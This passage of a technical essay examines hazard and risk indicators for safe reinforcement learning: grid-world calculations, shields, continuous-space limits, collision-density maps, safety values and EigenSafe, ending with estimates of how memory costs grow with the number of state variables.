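# Scaling hazard and risk indicators from grid worlds to real robots

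## How the two indicators work in a grid world

For each situation a robot can be in, a hazard indicator gives the probability of a failure, such as a collision or a fall, within the next few steps. A risk indicator also weights each failure by its severity, so a scratched bumper counts for less than a broken arm. Interest in these indicators comes largely from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. On a physical robot, some of the errors are crashes, and a program that can check how dangerous a situation is before it acts has a chance to avoid them.

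The method is easiest to try in a grid world, a toy environment where the map is a board of square cells and the robot moves one cell at a time. Real robots have continuous positions and speeds, many joints, and sensors that miss things. How much of the method still works on them depends on the assumptions behind the grid-world calculation.

The *state* is everything about the robot and its surroundings that the model uses to predict what happens next. In the grid world, it is the cell the robot occupies. In each state the robot takes an *action*, and its *policy* is the rule for choosing that action, possibly at random with fixed probabilities. A *Markov decision process* consists of the states, the actions, a reward for each move and a table of transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′. "Markov" refers to the assumption that this chance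 depends only on the current state and action, not on how the robot got there. The *failure set* is the set of states that count as failures, and the *horizon* is the number of steps ahead that an indicator covers.

### The definitions

The two indicators under these names come from Fiorino, Naeem and colleagues (2024), in *Defining a Metric-Driven Approach for Learning Hazardous Situations*. They divide the states into safe states and failure states f₁ to f_M, and write h(f | s, l) for the probability of getting from state s to failure f with a horizon of l steps. The Hazard Indicator adds these probabilities up over all failures. The Risk Indicator multiplies each by the cost c of its failure before adding:

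H(s, l) = h(f₁ | s, l) + … + h(f_M | s, l)

R(s, l) = c₁ h(f₁ | s, l) + … + c_M h(f_M | s, l)

If every failure costs 1, the two are the same. Otherwise the Risk Indicator is an expected cost and can exceed 1.

For a horizon of zero the answer is immediate: 1 in a failure state, 0 in a safe one. Longer horizons follow by recursion, a step the paper leaves to the reader:

H(s, l) = Σₐ π(a | s) Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) H(s′, l − 1)

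Here π(a | s) is the probability that the policy picks action a in state s, and H is always 1 in a failure state, at any horizon. With a horizon of three steps, the danger of any other cell is the average two-step danger of the cells the robot may move to next. Computing H for a board of sixty cells, with four moves and a horizon of three, takes about 700 multiplications.

The printed formula gives the probability that the robot is in the failure state at exactly step l, but the sentence beside it describes reaching the failure in at most l steps. These agree only if failure states are absorbing, meaning that a robot that enters one never leaves. If the robot could instead drive through the failure cell, the formula would give a cell diagonal to the failure a hazard of zero after three moves. The diagonal cell is two moves away, and each move changes the colour of the square, as on a chessboard,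 so the robot cannot be on the failure cell after exactly three moves. A cell directly beside the failure would score 9/64, or 0.141. With absorbing failures, the two cells score 0.125 and 0.328. Fiorino and colleagues call their failure states terminal and count paths accordingly in their worked example, so they surely mean the absorbing version.

### Sixty cells, three steps

The grid has ten rows and six columns. In the simplest of four cases, the only failure cell is in row 4, column 2 (counting from zero), and the robot moves up, down, left or right with probability 1/4 each. If it moves into the wall, it stays where it is. The horizon is three steps.

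Their worked example is the cell directly below the failure. Six paths of at most three moves lead from there to the failure. One is a single step up, with probability 1/4. The other five are detours of three moves, such as right, left, up, each with probability 1/64. The total is 1/4 + 5/64 = 21/64, or 0.328. They round 1/64 to 0.016 and get 0.33, a difference that matters later. Running the recursion over the whole board gives the following values, compared with the two thresholds that Fiorino and colleagues later use.

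| Cell, relative to the failure | Cells | Hazard at three steps | Above 0.12 | Above 0.33 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The failure itself | 1 | 1 | yes | yes |
| Directly beside it | 4 | 21/64 = 0.328 | yes | no |
| Diagonal to it | 4 | 8/64 = 0.125 | yes | no |
| Two away in a straight line | 4 | 4/64 = 0.063 (5/64 for the one against the wall) | no | no |
| A knight's move away | 8 | 3/64 = 0.047 | no | no |
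| Three away in a straight line | 3 | 1/64 = 0.016 | no | no |
| All others | 36 | 0 | no | no |

More than half the cells on the board have a score of exactly zero, which means only that no three-move path from them reaches the failure. A robot four cells away and heading straight for the failure has the same score as one in the far corner. This is harmless on the board because a robot can always change direction within one move.

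The second case adds another failure in row 7, column 3, at equal cost. Both failures contribute to the scores of the cells between them. The cell directly below the old failure rises from 0.328 to 0.375 because three further paths lead from it to the new one, and the cell directly above the new failure has the same score by symmetry. In the third case the costs differ, and the Risk Indicator replaces the Hazard Indicator. The paper describes the new failure's cost as a third of the old one's in one place and as "one-third lower" in another. If the costs are 1 and 1/3, the cell below the old failure scores 0.344 and the cell above the new one scores 0.156. A robot forced to pass through one of these cells should choose the one near the less costly failure, which the Hazard Indicator alone could not identify because it scores both cells at 0.375.

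The fourth case returns to a single failure, but moves now go up with probability 0.7 and in each other direction with probability 0.1. The cell below the failure has a hazard of 0.777, and the cell above it has 0.111. The cell two below the failure has a hazard of 0.49, well above the 0.129 of the cells immediately to the failure's left and right, so distance from the failure is no longer a reliable guide to danger.

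The tilted board also shows that the score depends on both the cell and the robot's policy, meaning how it chooses its moves. The hazard of 0.328 is for a robot that moves at random. In the same cell, a robot that knows where the failure is and walks around it has a hazard of 0, and one that deliberately drives into it has a hazard of 1. Fiorino and colleagues leave the policy out of their notation and compute the indicator once, for random moves. This suits a learner in its first episodes, when it moves more or less at random, but becomes less suitable as training goes on.

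### Using the numbers during training

Fiorino and colleagues tested the indicator in its intended role of keeping a learning robot out of danger. The robot starts in cell (0, 0) and has to reach cell (9, 4), at the far end of the grid, in as few moves as possible. They used two standard learning methods, both of which keep a table of the reward to expect from each action in each cell. Monte Carlo control waits until an episode is over and then corrects the table using the total reward that followed each action. Q-learning corrects it after every move, using the best value in the table for the next cell. With either method, the robot usually takes the action that looks best and occasionally takes a random one. Where the indicator exceeds a threshold, a guided mode replaces this exploration and steers the robot towards cells with lower indicator values.

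For the single-failure board, the thresholds were 0.12 and 0.33. The lower one guards all eight cells around the failure. The higher one guards no safe cell if applied exactly, because the four cells directly beside the failure score 0.328. A robot on one of those cells would keep exploring freely, and a random move would take it into the failure one time in four. The program may instead round the score to 0.33 and count a tie as exceeding the threshold, which would guard the four cells. Or it may test the cell the robot is about to enter, in which case the 0.33 threshold blocks only the failure cell. The 2024 paper leaves this unclear. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning Training through Transformers Filtering* (Fiorino, 2026), the first author's later doctoral thesis, describes the program as testing the state the robot already occupies. In that case, whether the 0.33 threshold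 guards the four cells depends on the third decimal of their score.

Fiorino and colleagues report that the choice of threshold reduced the possibility of failure or removed it completely, and that the robot still learned the shortest route. The size of the reduction can't be determined, because the paper contains no count of failures with or without the indicator, no number of training episodes and no comparison with another method of safe learning. The task is also lenient, because on the single-failure board the robot can avoid the guarded ring without taking a longer route. The shortest route takes 13 moves, and going along the top row to column 4 and then straight down, which avoids the ring, also takes 13.

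The remaining experiment, which has no robot, models a controller that guides a patient through a nuclear medicine department by sending messages to the patient's phone. The patient should go from reception to the waiting room, the injection room, a "hot" waiting room for patients who have received the radioactive substance, and finally the diagnostic room. A patient who strays from this order risks exposure to radiation. The model builds on earlier work by some of the same researchers and has 14 states. Two of these are failure states, one for a patient in a risk position and one for a breakdown of the system. Fiorino and colleagues again treat all messages as equally likely and start with a horizon of one step, so the Hazard Indicator is the share of messages that lead directly to a failure state.

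This controller learned with SARSA, a relative of Q-learning that updates its table using the value of the action it takes next, whether or not that action is the best. A threshold of 0.33 prevented every failure during training. A threshold of 0.5 made failures rarer than without the indicator, though again the paper gives no counts. The paper's list of states and messages suggests why the results differed. In four of the states, one message in two is dangerous, and in two others, one in three is. One third is just above 0.33, so the lower threshold protects all six states, while the higher one leaves at least the last two unprotected.

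Lengthening the horizon to two steps makes the hazard positive in states where no single message does harm. The hazard at reception rises from 0 to 1/4, because half the messages there send a patient who has had no injection to the hot waiting room, where half the messages end in a risk position. But Fiorino and colleagues advise keeping the horizon short, because they found very large values made the indicator less useful.

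### Older relatives

The probability of failure has a longer history as a measure of risk. Geibel and Wysotzki proposed one version in 2005, which *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2014) restates: the risk of a state under a policy is the probability that a robot following that policy from that state ends up in an error state. Error states are terminal by definition, so the definition doesn't need to distinguish "at step l" from "within l steps". The notation includes the policy. The definition has no horizon, and the Hazard Indicator is the same quantity with a limit on the number of steps.

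García and Fernández worked on tasks with continuous states, such as balancing a pole and hovering a helicopter. They replaced the probability of failure with a yes-or-no test, in which a state counts as risky if it lies too far from every state in the robot's memory of earlier safe behaviour. The test measures how unfamiliar a state is, which is much easier to compute than a probability of failure but less informative.

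Computer scientists who verify systems by mathematical proof call the quantity with a step limit bounded reachability. In *Towards Responsible AI*, Cano Córdoba (2025) defines it as the probability of reaching a target set in at most k steps under a given policy, which is exactly the Hazard Indicator with the policy made explicit. He also defines the smallest and largest values that any policy can achieve. For a cell beside the failure on the single-failure board with ordinary moves, these are 0 and 1, while the random robot's value is 0.328.

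The smallest value is the basis of the probabilistic shield, a component that blocks dangerous actions, which Jansen and colleagues introduced in 2020. For each action, the shield's designer computes the highest probability of avoiding failure after taking it. The shield allows the action if that probability is at least a fraction λ of the highest available in the state. In Cano Córdoba's example, λ is 0.6 and the safest action avoids failure with probability 0.75, so the shield allows actions with a probability of at least 0.45. A stricter variant requires a probability of at least 0.6, but in some states no action qualifies and the robot has to take the safest one available. On Fiorino and colleagues' first board, any shield with λ above zero would block only the four moves that step into the failure. The Hazard Indicator, with a threshold of 0.12, has to flag eight cells for the same protection,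 because it treats a cell as dangerous if a careless robot might fail there, even if a careful robot would be safe.

Cano Córdoba also shows that a limit on each decision does not limit the danger of a whole run. For example, an action might lead to failure one time in ten and otherwise return the robot to where it started. With λ at 0.9, a shield without a step limit can allow this action every time, and a robot that keeps choosing it is certain to fail eventually. A threshold on the Hazard Indicator has the same limitation, because a value of 0.1 over three steps covers only those steps, and a robot in service takes millions.

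Safety engineers use the word "hazard" differently. According to the summary in *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026), the machinery standard ISO 12100 defines a hazard as a potential source of harm, for instance a hot surface or a heavy load. A hazardous situation arises when a person is exposed to the hazard, and harm is the injury or damage that may follow. None of these is a probability. An engineer who asks for the hazards of a robot arm expects a list of its dangerous parts and properties, not a Hazard Indicator of 0.328.

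### What the authors concede, and what Fiorino did next

The main limitation, which Fiorino and colleagues acknowledge, is that the indicators assume discrete states and a robot that always knows which state it is in. They are of limited use when states are continuous or partly hidden, and the computation grows with the number of states. Fiorino and colleagues propose investigating function approximation, which replaces the table of values with a formula or network that estimates them, and probabilistic methods for states the robot cannot fully observe.

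The recursion also needs the transition probabilities and the location of every failure before the robot takes its first step, a requirement the paper makes less prominent. Monte Carlo control, Q-learning and SARSA are attractive because they need neither. The 2024 paper contrasts its indicators with shields, which it says rely on "predefined safety models", and claims more flexibility. In his thesis two years later, Fiorino presents the same ten-by-six board as an example of how to specify a shield. He lists the general drawbacks of shields: they are only as good as the model behind them, they can slow learning down, and their safety specifications are hard to write when danger depends on how events unfold over time. He concludes that a shield is no use to a learner without a model, because it needs one in advance. The same criticism fairly applies to the Hazard Indicator, which also needs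 a model in advance.

His alternative does not use transition probabilities. A Transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, learns only from examples of safe behaviour. It takes the sequence of states so far and outputs a score for each available action, and the learner may choose only actions whose score exceeds a threshold.

The first test is a five-by-five board with two fixed traps and a third that moves every three steps. The cell alone doesn't predict what happens next, so the Hazard Indicator would need a state that also includes the current point in the trap's nine-step cycle, which would turn 25 cells into 225 states. The Transformer learned the pattern from 325 safe paths of 25 steps each, only four of which reached the goal. During the training that followed, the robot entered no trap in 35,215 steps and found the optimal route of eight moves. Fiorino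 did not run the same learner without the filter and only estimates that it would have hit traps "potentially thousands of times".

Fiorino then moved to a simulator of type 1 diabetes, in which the actions are 15 rates of insulin delivery and a failure is a glucose reading outside the range of 70 to 180 mg/dL. The Transformer learned from 900 safe sequences. In a stress test, where the program picked at random among the actions the filter allowed, glucose stayed in range for 99.2 per cent of 3.61 million steps, leaving 28,501 unsafe readings. He says the patient model's randomness makes it impossible to avoid every failure.

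Unlike the Hazard Indicator, the Transformer's scores always add up to 1 across the available actions, so they rank the actions against each other and give no probability of failure. If all five moves on the small board are equally safe, each scores 0.2. If all five are equally deadly, each could also score 0.2, and the filter would permit them all because the threshold is 0.15. The filter always permits at least one move, whatever the environment, because at least one of five scores that add up to 1 must be 0.2 or more. The same holds for 15 insulin rates and a threshold of 0.05. Fiorino remarks that the filter never left the robot without a permitted action and suggests that the nature of the environments may be part of the reason, but the result follows from the scores and thresholds alone. A robot cornered by traps would still get a permitted move without any warning, whereas the Hazard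 Indicator would have been close to 1.

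## Theory on what the indicators mean in continuous space

The Hazard Indicator, as published, does not converge to anything useful when it is computed on a grid laid over a real floor, using smaller and smaller cells. This refinement is the obvious way to apply the indicator to a floor, which has no cells of its own, but Fiorino and colleagues do not attempt it. The analysis here uses only textbook facts about random walks, and its numbers are worked examples, not measurements.

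### What happens as the cells shrink

A horizon of three steps reaches three cells, so the hazard is positive up to 3 m from the failure on 1 m cells, 30 cm on 10 cm cells, and 3 mm on 1 mm cells. If the horizon stays at three steps as the cells shrink, the hazard at every point outside the failure set eventually becomes zero.

A horizon can also be too long. Suppose the board is finite, every cell can be reached from every other, and only a failure ends the walk. A random walker then eventually reaches the failure with probability 1 from any cell, so with a very long horizon the far corner scores almost the same as the cell next to the failure. This is probably why Fiorino and colleagues found that very long horizons spoiled the indicator. A goal cell that also ends the walk would prevent this, because the limit would then be the probability of reaching the failure before the goal.

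The natural fix is to measure the horizon in seconds. A robot driving at 1 m/s with a 3 s horizon makes three moves on 1 m cells and thirty on 10 cm cells. The typical (root-mean-square) distance a random walker ends up from its start is the cell size times the square root of the number of moves. That gives 1.73 m on 1 m cells, 0.55 m on 10 cm cells and 0.17 m on 1 cm cells. The robot drives 3 m in every case, but on smaller cells it changes direction more often, so more of its movement cancels out.

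A robot that starts 1 m from the top of a long flight of stairs and moves at random has a hazard of 0.45 on 1 m cells but about 0.01 on 10 cm cells, with the same stairs, speed and horizon. The cell size sets how often the robot changes direction, so "move at random" is a different policy on every grid.

### The Brownian limit

As the cells shrink, the typical distance a random walk covers stays the same if the number of moves grows as the inverse square of the cell size. For example, three moves on 1 m cells become 300 on 10 cm cells and 30,000 on 1 cm cells. The walk then approaches Brownian motion, the random motion of a pollen grain in water, and the Hazard Indicator approaches the probability u(x, t) that a Brownian path starting at x touches the failure set within time t.

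The equation for u comes straight from the grid recursion, in which the hazard of a cell is the average hazard of its four neighbours one move earlier. Subtract the cell's own earlier value from both sides. The left side becomes a rate of change in time, and the right side becomes the gap between a point and its surroundings, which the Laplacian ∇²u measures in continuous space:

∂u/∂t = D ∇²u, with D = d²/(4τ)

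Here d is the cell size and τ is the time per move. Three conditions complete the problem. On the failure set, u is always 1, and everywhere else it starts at 0. At a wall, u has zero slope perpendicular to the wall, because a robot that drives into it stays where it is.

The hazard follows the equation for heat spreading through a plate. The failure set is a hot object at temperature 1, the rest of the plate starts cold, the walls insulate, and the hazard of a point is its temperature after t seconds. In a closed room, everything eventually warms up to 1, so the long-horizon problem remains in continuous space.

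For the stairs, the solution is a standard function, which the coarse grid approximates fairly well. Distances are measured from the centre of the nearest failure cell.

| Distance to the stairs | 1 m cells, three moves | Brownian limit, 3 s |
|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 0.453 | 0.414 |
| 2 m | 0.125 | 0.102 |
| 3 m | 0.016 | 0.014 |
| 4 m | 0 | 0.001 |

A continuous version of the indicator exists, but it describes a robot with infinite speed. The robot must drive at 10 m/s to make 300 moves of 10 cm in 3 s, and at 100 m/s on 1 cm cells. Its speed grows without bound as the cells shrink, so every point in the room has some hazard after any time, however short. A designer who wants a continuous limit that applies to a real robot has to state the policy in physical units, such as speeds and turning rates, before refining the grid.

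### Failures need size

The failure in the grid world is a single cell, which shrinks to a point as the grid becomes finer. In two or more dimensions, Brownian motion hits any given point with probability zero, so the indicator would be zero everywhere outside the failure, even at an infinite horizon.

The probability of touching an obstacle declines slowly as the obstacle shrinks, so somebody who refined the grid once or twice might mistake the drop for numerical error. For example, a robot starts 1 m from the centre of a round obstacle and wanders until it either touches the obstacle or gets 10 m away from the centre. It touches the obstacle with probability 0.77 if the radius is 50 cm, 0.43 if it is 5 cm and 0.30 if it is 5 mm.

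Failures must therefore be sets with nonzero size. For collisions, that size comes from the robot's body. A robot of 30 cm radius hits a thin post whenever its centre comes within 30 cm of the post, so the failure set for the centre is a disc of that radius around the post.

### Collision density instead of cells

Mobile robots often store their surroundings in an occupancy grid, a map that gives each cell a probability of containing an obstacle. One way to calculate a path's collision probability is to multiply the probabilities that each cell on the path is free and subtract the product from 1, but the result depends on the cell size. If every cell has an occupancy probability of 1 per cent, a 10 m path has a collision probability of 63 per cent with 10 cm cells, 87 per cent with 5 cm cells and almost 100 per cent with 1 cm cells. The random walker's hazard had the same fault, except that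 it fell as the grid was refined, whereas the collision probability rises.

Laconte, Debain and colleagues (2019), in *Lambda-Field*, illustrate the problem with an occupancy of 0.1, where a path over two cells scores 0.19 and the same path over four half-sized cells scores 0.34. The multiplication treats neighbouring cells as independent, although one wall usually fills several of them. Their remedy is to store a density of collisions per square metre, λ, in place of a probability per cell. A small patch of area Δa causes a collision with probability λΔa. Multiplying the chances of getting through all the patches, and letting the patches shrink, gives

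P(collision) = 1 − exp(−∫ λ(x) dx)

with the integral taken over the area the robot sweeps. Halving a cell halves its contribution to the integral, so the total doesn't change. In their worked path the robot crosses 58 cells with λ = 0.1 and one with λ = 2, each of 0.04 m². The integral is 0.312 and the collision probability is 0.27.

The density comes from a lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser beams. Let h be the number of beams that ended in a cell, m the number that passed through it, and e the area within which the sensor can place an obstacle. The estimate is then

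λ = (1/e) ln(1 + h/m)

Substituting this into the collision formula gives a patch of area e a collision probability of h/(h + m), the share of beams that stopped there. The result still depends on a length scale, but that scale now comes from the sensor, whose accuracy an engineer can look up, rather than from an arbitrary choice of cell size.

Laconte and colleagues mapped an outdoor site with 10 cm cells and an error area of 0.04 m². The density map kept a roundabout planted with small bushes, which largely disappeared from the ordinary occupancy grid because many beams passed between the branches and the cells converged to "free". While mapping, the robot followed a pedestrian. Every second it sampled possible movements, discarded those whose risk exceeded a limit, and stayed still if none remained.

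Risk here means the robot's expected loss of momentum in its first collision on the path. *A Novel Occupancy Mapping Framework for Risk-Aware Path Planning in Unstructured Environments* (Laconte, Kasmi and colleagues, 2021) extends this definition to obstacles that give way, such as tall grass, which stops as many laser beams as a wall does. The framework gives each cell a probability distribution over the mass of whatever stands in it, and counts only collisions with objects heavy enough to stop the robot. The robot can then cross grass while still allowing for the chance that the grass hides a rock.

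The 2021 paper also analyzes an earlier fix by Heiden, Hausman and Sukhatme, which removed the dependence on cell size by accumulating risk over the time a robot spends in each place. Under that formula, a 10 m path with an occupancy of 0.1 is safe with probability 0.35 at 1 m/s and 0.81 at 5 m/s. The faster robot looks safer because it spends less time near the obstacles. Heiden and colleagues' other formula avoids this by accumulating risk over distance. A formula evidently has to accumulate risk over a quantity that makes physical sense, as well as remove the dependence on cell size.

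### Three candidates for a continuous indicator

A collision density covers fixed obstacles along a given path, but a general indicator has to cover whatever the robot might do next. The three serious candidates are the probability of failure under the deployed policy, the lowest failure probability any policy could achieve, and the worst-case safety value.

The deployed-policy probability most directly extends the Hazard Indicator. It is the probability that the robot reaches the failure set within T seconds, given its present state and the controller it actually runs. An operator can check it by counting failures. Of a thousand robots with a score of 0.05, about fifty should fail within T seconds. Because the probability depends on the controller, changing the controller makes every existing score out of date.

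The best-policy probability removes this dependence by taking the minimum over all policies, so it measures the danger of a situation separately from the clumsiness of a particular controller. The probabilistic shield is based on this quantity. Computing it requires optimising over every possible policy, and a low score doesn't show that a robot is safe if its controller is far from the best. Long horizons are also a problem, because over an infinite horizon the probability of staying safe is typically zero everywhere unless some policy can keep the system safe with certainty (Jang, Park and colleagues, 2025, *EigenSafe*).

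The safety value does without probabilities. Let g(x) be the margin in state x, meaning the distance to the failure set, positive outside it and negative inside. The robot chooses its actions to keep the margin large. An imagined opponent chooses the disturbances, such as wind or a slippery floor, to make it small, within bounds that the designer sets. The safety value is the smallest margin on the resulting path:

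V(x) = max over policies, min over disturbances, min over times t, of g(x(t))

If V(x) is below zero, then for every policy there is a permitted disturbance that leads to failure.

A braking robot makes this concrete. It drives straight at a wall, with a gap d in front of it, a speed v and brakes that slow it by a m/s every second. It can't steer. Under full braking it stops after v²/(2a) metres, so the best it can do is to stop with a margin of

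V = d − v²/(2a)

At 2 m/s, with a = 2 m/s², the robot needs 1 m to stop. With a gap of 3 m, V is 2 m. With a gap of 0.5 m, V is −0.5 m and the collision is unavoidable, even though the robot hasn't touched the wall yet. At 1 m/s, the same 0.5 m gap gives V = +0.25 m. Whether the robot is safe therefore depends on its velocity as well as its position, so the state must include both. This problem didn't arise in the grid world because the robot could reverse direction within a single move.

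In this example, negative values also determine how fast the robot hits the wall. The impact speed is √(−2aV), which is 1.4 m/s for V = −0.5 m and 0.2 m/s for V = −0.01 m.

The candidates give different results once braking is uncertain. Suppose the floor is wet with probability 0.05, a wet floor halves the deceleration to 1 m/s², and the robot can't tell whether the floor is wet. The robot drives at 2 m/s, and its controller brakes fully once the gap is 1.2 m or less.

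| Gap | Failure probability, deployed controller | Failure probability, best policy | Safety value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 m | 0.05 | 0 | +0.5 m |
| 1.5 m | 0.05 | 0.05 | −0.5 m |
| 0.8 m | 1 | 1 | −1.2 m |

At 2.5 m, only the deployed-policy probability reveals that the controller brakes too late for a wet floor. At 1.5 m, the safety value is negative even though the robot stops in time 95% of the time.

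Because of that pessimism, the designer doesn't need probabilities, only a limit on how slippery the floor can get, and the guarantee holds over an unlimited horizon. V also suits a safety filter, which can let any controller drive while V is well above zero and take over as V approaches zero. The method depends on choosing good bounds. If they are too narrow, the robot meets a floor more slippery than the model allows, which causes a false-safe error. If they are too wide, V is negative almost everywhere and the robot can't work. Jang and colleagues also object that safety values don't correspond to the actual probability of staying safe, and that a robot guided by them may give up performance unnecessarily. The middle row of the table shows an example.

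No candidate is best by every criterion. The safety value is the strongest candidate for a filter that must work with unseen controllers, because it stays valid when the controller changes. The deployed-policy probability is better for judging a finished robot, because it is the only candidate that can be compared with a count of failures.

### Long horizons and EigenSafe

Jang and colleagues keep the deployed policy and deal with the horizon by asking how fast the probability of survival decays. In a two-cell corridor, for example, cell A lies next to a failure and cell B is a dead end behind it. From A, the robot moves to the failure or to B with probability 1/2 each. From B, it moves to A or bumps into the wall and stays, with probability 1/2 each.

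After three steps, the robot has survived with probability 0.375 if it started in A and 0.625 if it started in B. After ten steps the figures are 0.087 and 0.141. After fifty, both cells have a hazard above 0.9999, and no practical threshold could separate them. Yet the ratio between the two survival probabilities has settled at 0.618, and each further step multiplies both of them by 0.809. In general, for large t,

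Z(t, x) ≈ c φ(x) γᵗ

where Z is the probability of surviving t steps from state x and c is a constant. The number γ, the dominant eigenvalue, is a single grade for the robot and its policy together: 0.809 in the corridor, and close to 1 for a safe machine. The function φ, the dominant eigenfunction, ranks the states: 0.618 for A and 1 for B. Neither depends on a choice of horizon.

A score of 0.618 means that a robot in A is 0.618 times as likely to survive in the long run as a robot in the safest state, so the score is a ratio rather than a probability of survival. It does not determine the chance of surviving the next three seconds, because the approximation holds only once the early differences have died out.

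The mathematics requires a bounded safe region, noise that spreads smoothly, and a robot that can get from any safe state to any other before it fails. Jang and colleagues consider these conditions mild for real robots, since some noise is always present. The last condition is doubtful for the braking robot half a metre from the wall at 2 m/s. It has not failed yet, but it would need an implausible amount of luck to return to the rest of the safe region. The proof that φ is positive everywhere doesn't cover such states, for which the correct score would be zero.

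To choose actions, a robot needs a score for each action as well as each state, and Jang and colleagues train a neural network to provide these scores. They train it on recorded transitions, adjusting the scores until the score after each transition is, on average, γ times the score before it. They learn γ at the same time. This method doesn't need the table of transition probabilities that the Hazard Indicator requires.

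They tested the method on four simulated tasks: a running robot that must keep its body low, a hopping robot that must keep its body high, a lunar lander, and a four-legged robot that carries a ball on a plate. The states have between 8 and 30 dimensions. They compared the method with a learner that had no safety constraint and with two published safe-learning methods, RESPO and EFPPO, using four training runs per method. In the introduction, they describe the results as comparable to those of modern methods, but in the results section they claim a better balance of reward and safety on all four tasks. Because each method had only four runs, the more modest claim is safer to rely on.

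In the physical test, a UR3 robot arm had to pick up a bowl of almonds and pour them into a pan. Spilling almonds or hitting something counted as a failure. Human operators recorded 150 successful attempts and 203 failed ones. From these, one network learned to imitate the operators and another learned the safety scores. At each step, the imitating network proposed 50 actions, and the arm carried out the one with the tenth-highest score. This filtering worked better than imitation alone and better than imitating only the successful attempts. In one recorded run without the filter, the score dropped when the arm gripped the bowl poorly, before any almonds fell.

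The highest-scoring action did worse than the tenth-highest. Jang and colleagues attribute this to actions unlike any in the recordings, for which the network's scores are unreliable. They ran 20 trials per setting, so one spill changes a success rate by five percentage points. The state consisted of camera features, the arm's pose and the gripper's status, without speeds. By the argument from the braking robot, this is not quite a state, although the missing speeds may matter little for a slow arm.

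A harder problem is estimating γ when failures are rare. For a robot that makes ten decisions a second and fails once in a thousand hours, γ differs from 1 by about three parts in a hundred million. In the simulated tasks, the learner stored at most 50,000 transitions at a time, far too few to distinguish such a value from 1. Jang and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends on examples of failure and may confuse safe states with states that rarely appear in its data. EigenSafe also treats all failures alike, so it is a successor to the Hazard Indicator, not the Risk Indicator.

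### Weighting failures by cost

Moving the Risk Indicator to continuous space is formally easy. In the heat equation, the value on the failure set changes from 1 to the cost of the failure, c. This cost can vary with location and, once the state includes speed, with how hard the robot hits. Choosing the costs is harder. Fiorino and colleagues assume them, while Laconte and colleagues use the robot's mass times its speed towards the obstacle. That gives the risk a physical unit, but momentum is a poor measure of harm because hitting a child is worse than hitting a hedge with the same momentum.

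Even with perfect costs, the weighted sum is an average, so it can give a rare disaster the same score as a common minor harm. For example, a state with a 30 per cent chance of a scratch that costs 1 and a state with a 0.03 per cent chance of an injury that costs 1,000 both have a Risk Indicator of 0.3, so any threshold treats them alike. That may be reasonable for the owner of a large fleet, whose repair bills average out, but it is much less reasonable for the person standing next to the robot.

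The field test of the Lambda-Field capped risk at 1 kg m/s, and Laconte and colleagues conclude that they can be 95 per cent sure of no collision above that strength. But the cap applies to the expected loss of momentum, which is an average and doesn't guarantee that any single collision stays below it. A 100 kg robot moving at 1 m/s with a 1 per cent chance of hitting a wall has an expected loss of exactly 1 kg m/s, but it loses 100 kg m/s if it hits the wall. Their 95 per cent interval covers uncertainty about the map and doesn't limit the loss in an actual collision.

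One alternative is conditional value at risk, the average cost over the worst few outcomes. For the worst 0.1 per cent, the state with the scratch scores 1 and the state with the injury scores 300, a clear separation. However, the designer has to choose the percentage, and the estimate depends on events so rare that there are hardly any data on them. Jang and colleagues leave this measure to future work. Laconte and colleagues note that their expected loss satisfies the axioms that Majumdar and Pavone proposed for a sound measure of risk in robotics. Conditional value at risk also satisfies them, so the axioms can't be used to choose between the two measures.

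### Adding up risk along a path

*Robot Motion Risk Reasoning Framework* (Xiao, Dufek and Murphy, 2020) makes a more basic criticism. It defines the risk of a path as the probability that the robot doesn't finish it, whether because it crashes or gets stuck. Its motivating case is the 2007 Crandall Canyon mine disaster, in which a rescue robot failed on all four runs down a borehole. The causes were a broken lowering system, a blockage, a dirty lens and a tangled tether, most of which a map of obstacles would not have shown.

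They argue that a path's risk should be calculated by multiplying the chances of success at each location, because the robot has to get through every location to finish. Many path planners instead add up a value for each location. In their worked example, a tethered drone flies through twelve locations and faces a small risk at each from nearby obstacles, sharp turns and contact between the tether and obstacles. Multiplying the chances of success gives a 0.38 probability of not finishing, while adding the risks gives 0.46. On a longer path, the sum would exceed 1.

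This does not affect the Hazard Indicator, which adds probabilities over different failures, not over successive steps. At most one of those failures can happen, because the robot stops after its first failure. The Lambda-Field is also consistent with the multiplication, because it adds densities and converts the total into a probability only at the end.

The other criticism is that risk is not Markovian, meaning that it depends on how the robot reached a place as well as on the place itself. A robot that reaches a muddy spot with mud already on its wheels is more likely to get stuck than one with clean wheels. When Xiao and colleagues include such effects, the ranking of paths can change. In one example, a planner that considers only location prefers a path with a 0.31 probability of not finishing over a path between obstacles where that probability is 0.14. They assigned the underlying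 failure probabilities by hand, including a flat 0.03 for a tether contact in the worked example, so the examples show that history can reverse a ranking but not how often it does.

The muddy wheels show that location alone is not an adequate state, but the Markov assumption holds once the state includes the mud, just as it did for the braking robot once the state included speed. The planner in *Robot Risk-Awareness by Formal Risk Reasoning and Planning* (Xiao, Dufek and Murphy, 2019) in effect extends the state in this way to handle turns. It stores a separate risk for each direction from which the robot can enter a location, and so looks back two steps. That is enough to find the best path when the risk comes from obstacles and turns, but not when it comes from the tether, whose contacts depend on the whole route. To account for those contacts, the state would also have to include the tether's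 shape.

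## Calculations on how far a grid of cells can go

The direct way to compute an indicator for a continuous system is to divide its state space into cells, run the grid-world calculation on them, and bound the error. This needs no neural network, but the number of cells soon becomes unmanageable. The table gives the memory needed to store one 8-byte number per cell, with 100 points along each axis.

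| State variables | Example | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Position on a floor, heading | 8 MB |
| 4 | The same, with speed | 0.8 GB |
| 6 | A drone in a vertical plane: two coordinates, tilt, and their rates of change | 8 TB |
| 12 | A drone in full: position, orientation, and their rates of change | 8 × 10²⁴ bytes |

Each further variable multiplies the memory by 100. This exponential growth is the *curse of dimensionality*. Coarser cells don't help much. With 10 points per axis, a grid for the full drone still needs 8 TB, and if the drone's position ranges over 20 m, neighbouring points are more than 2 m apart. A robot arm with seven joints has 14 variables, an angle and a speed for each joint.

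These figures cover only the storage for the answer. Computing a failure probability also requires the chance of moving from each cell to every other cell. For a million cells, which is only three dimensions, the full table of these chances has 10¹² entries and takes up 8 TB. Programs save memory by leaving out entries that are zero or close to zero.

### Failure probabilities on a grid

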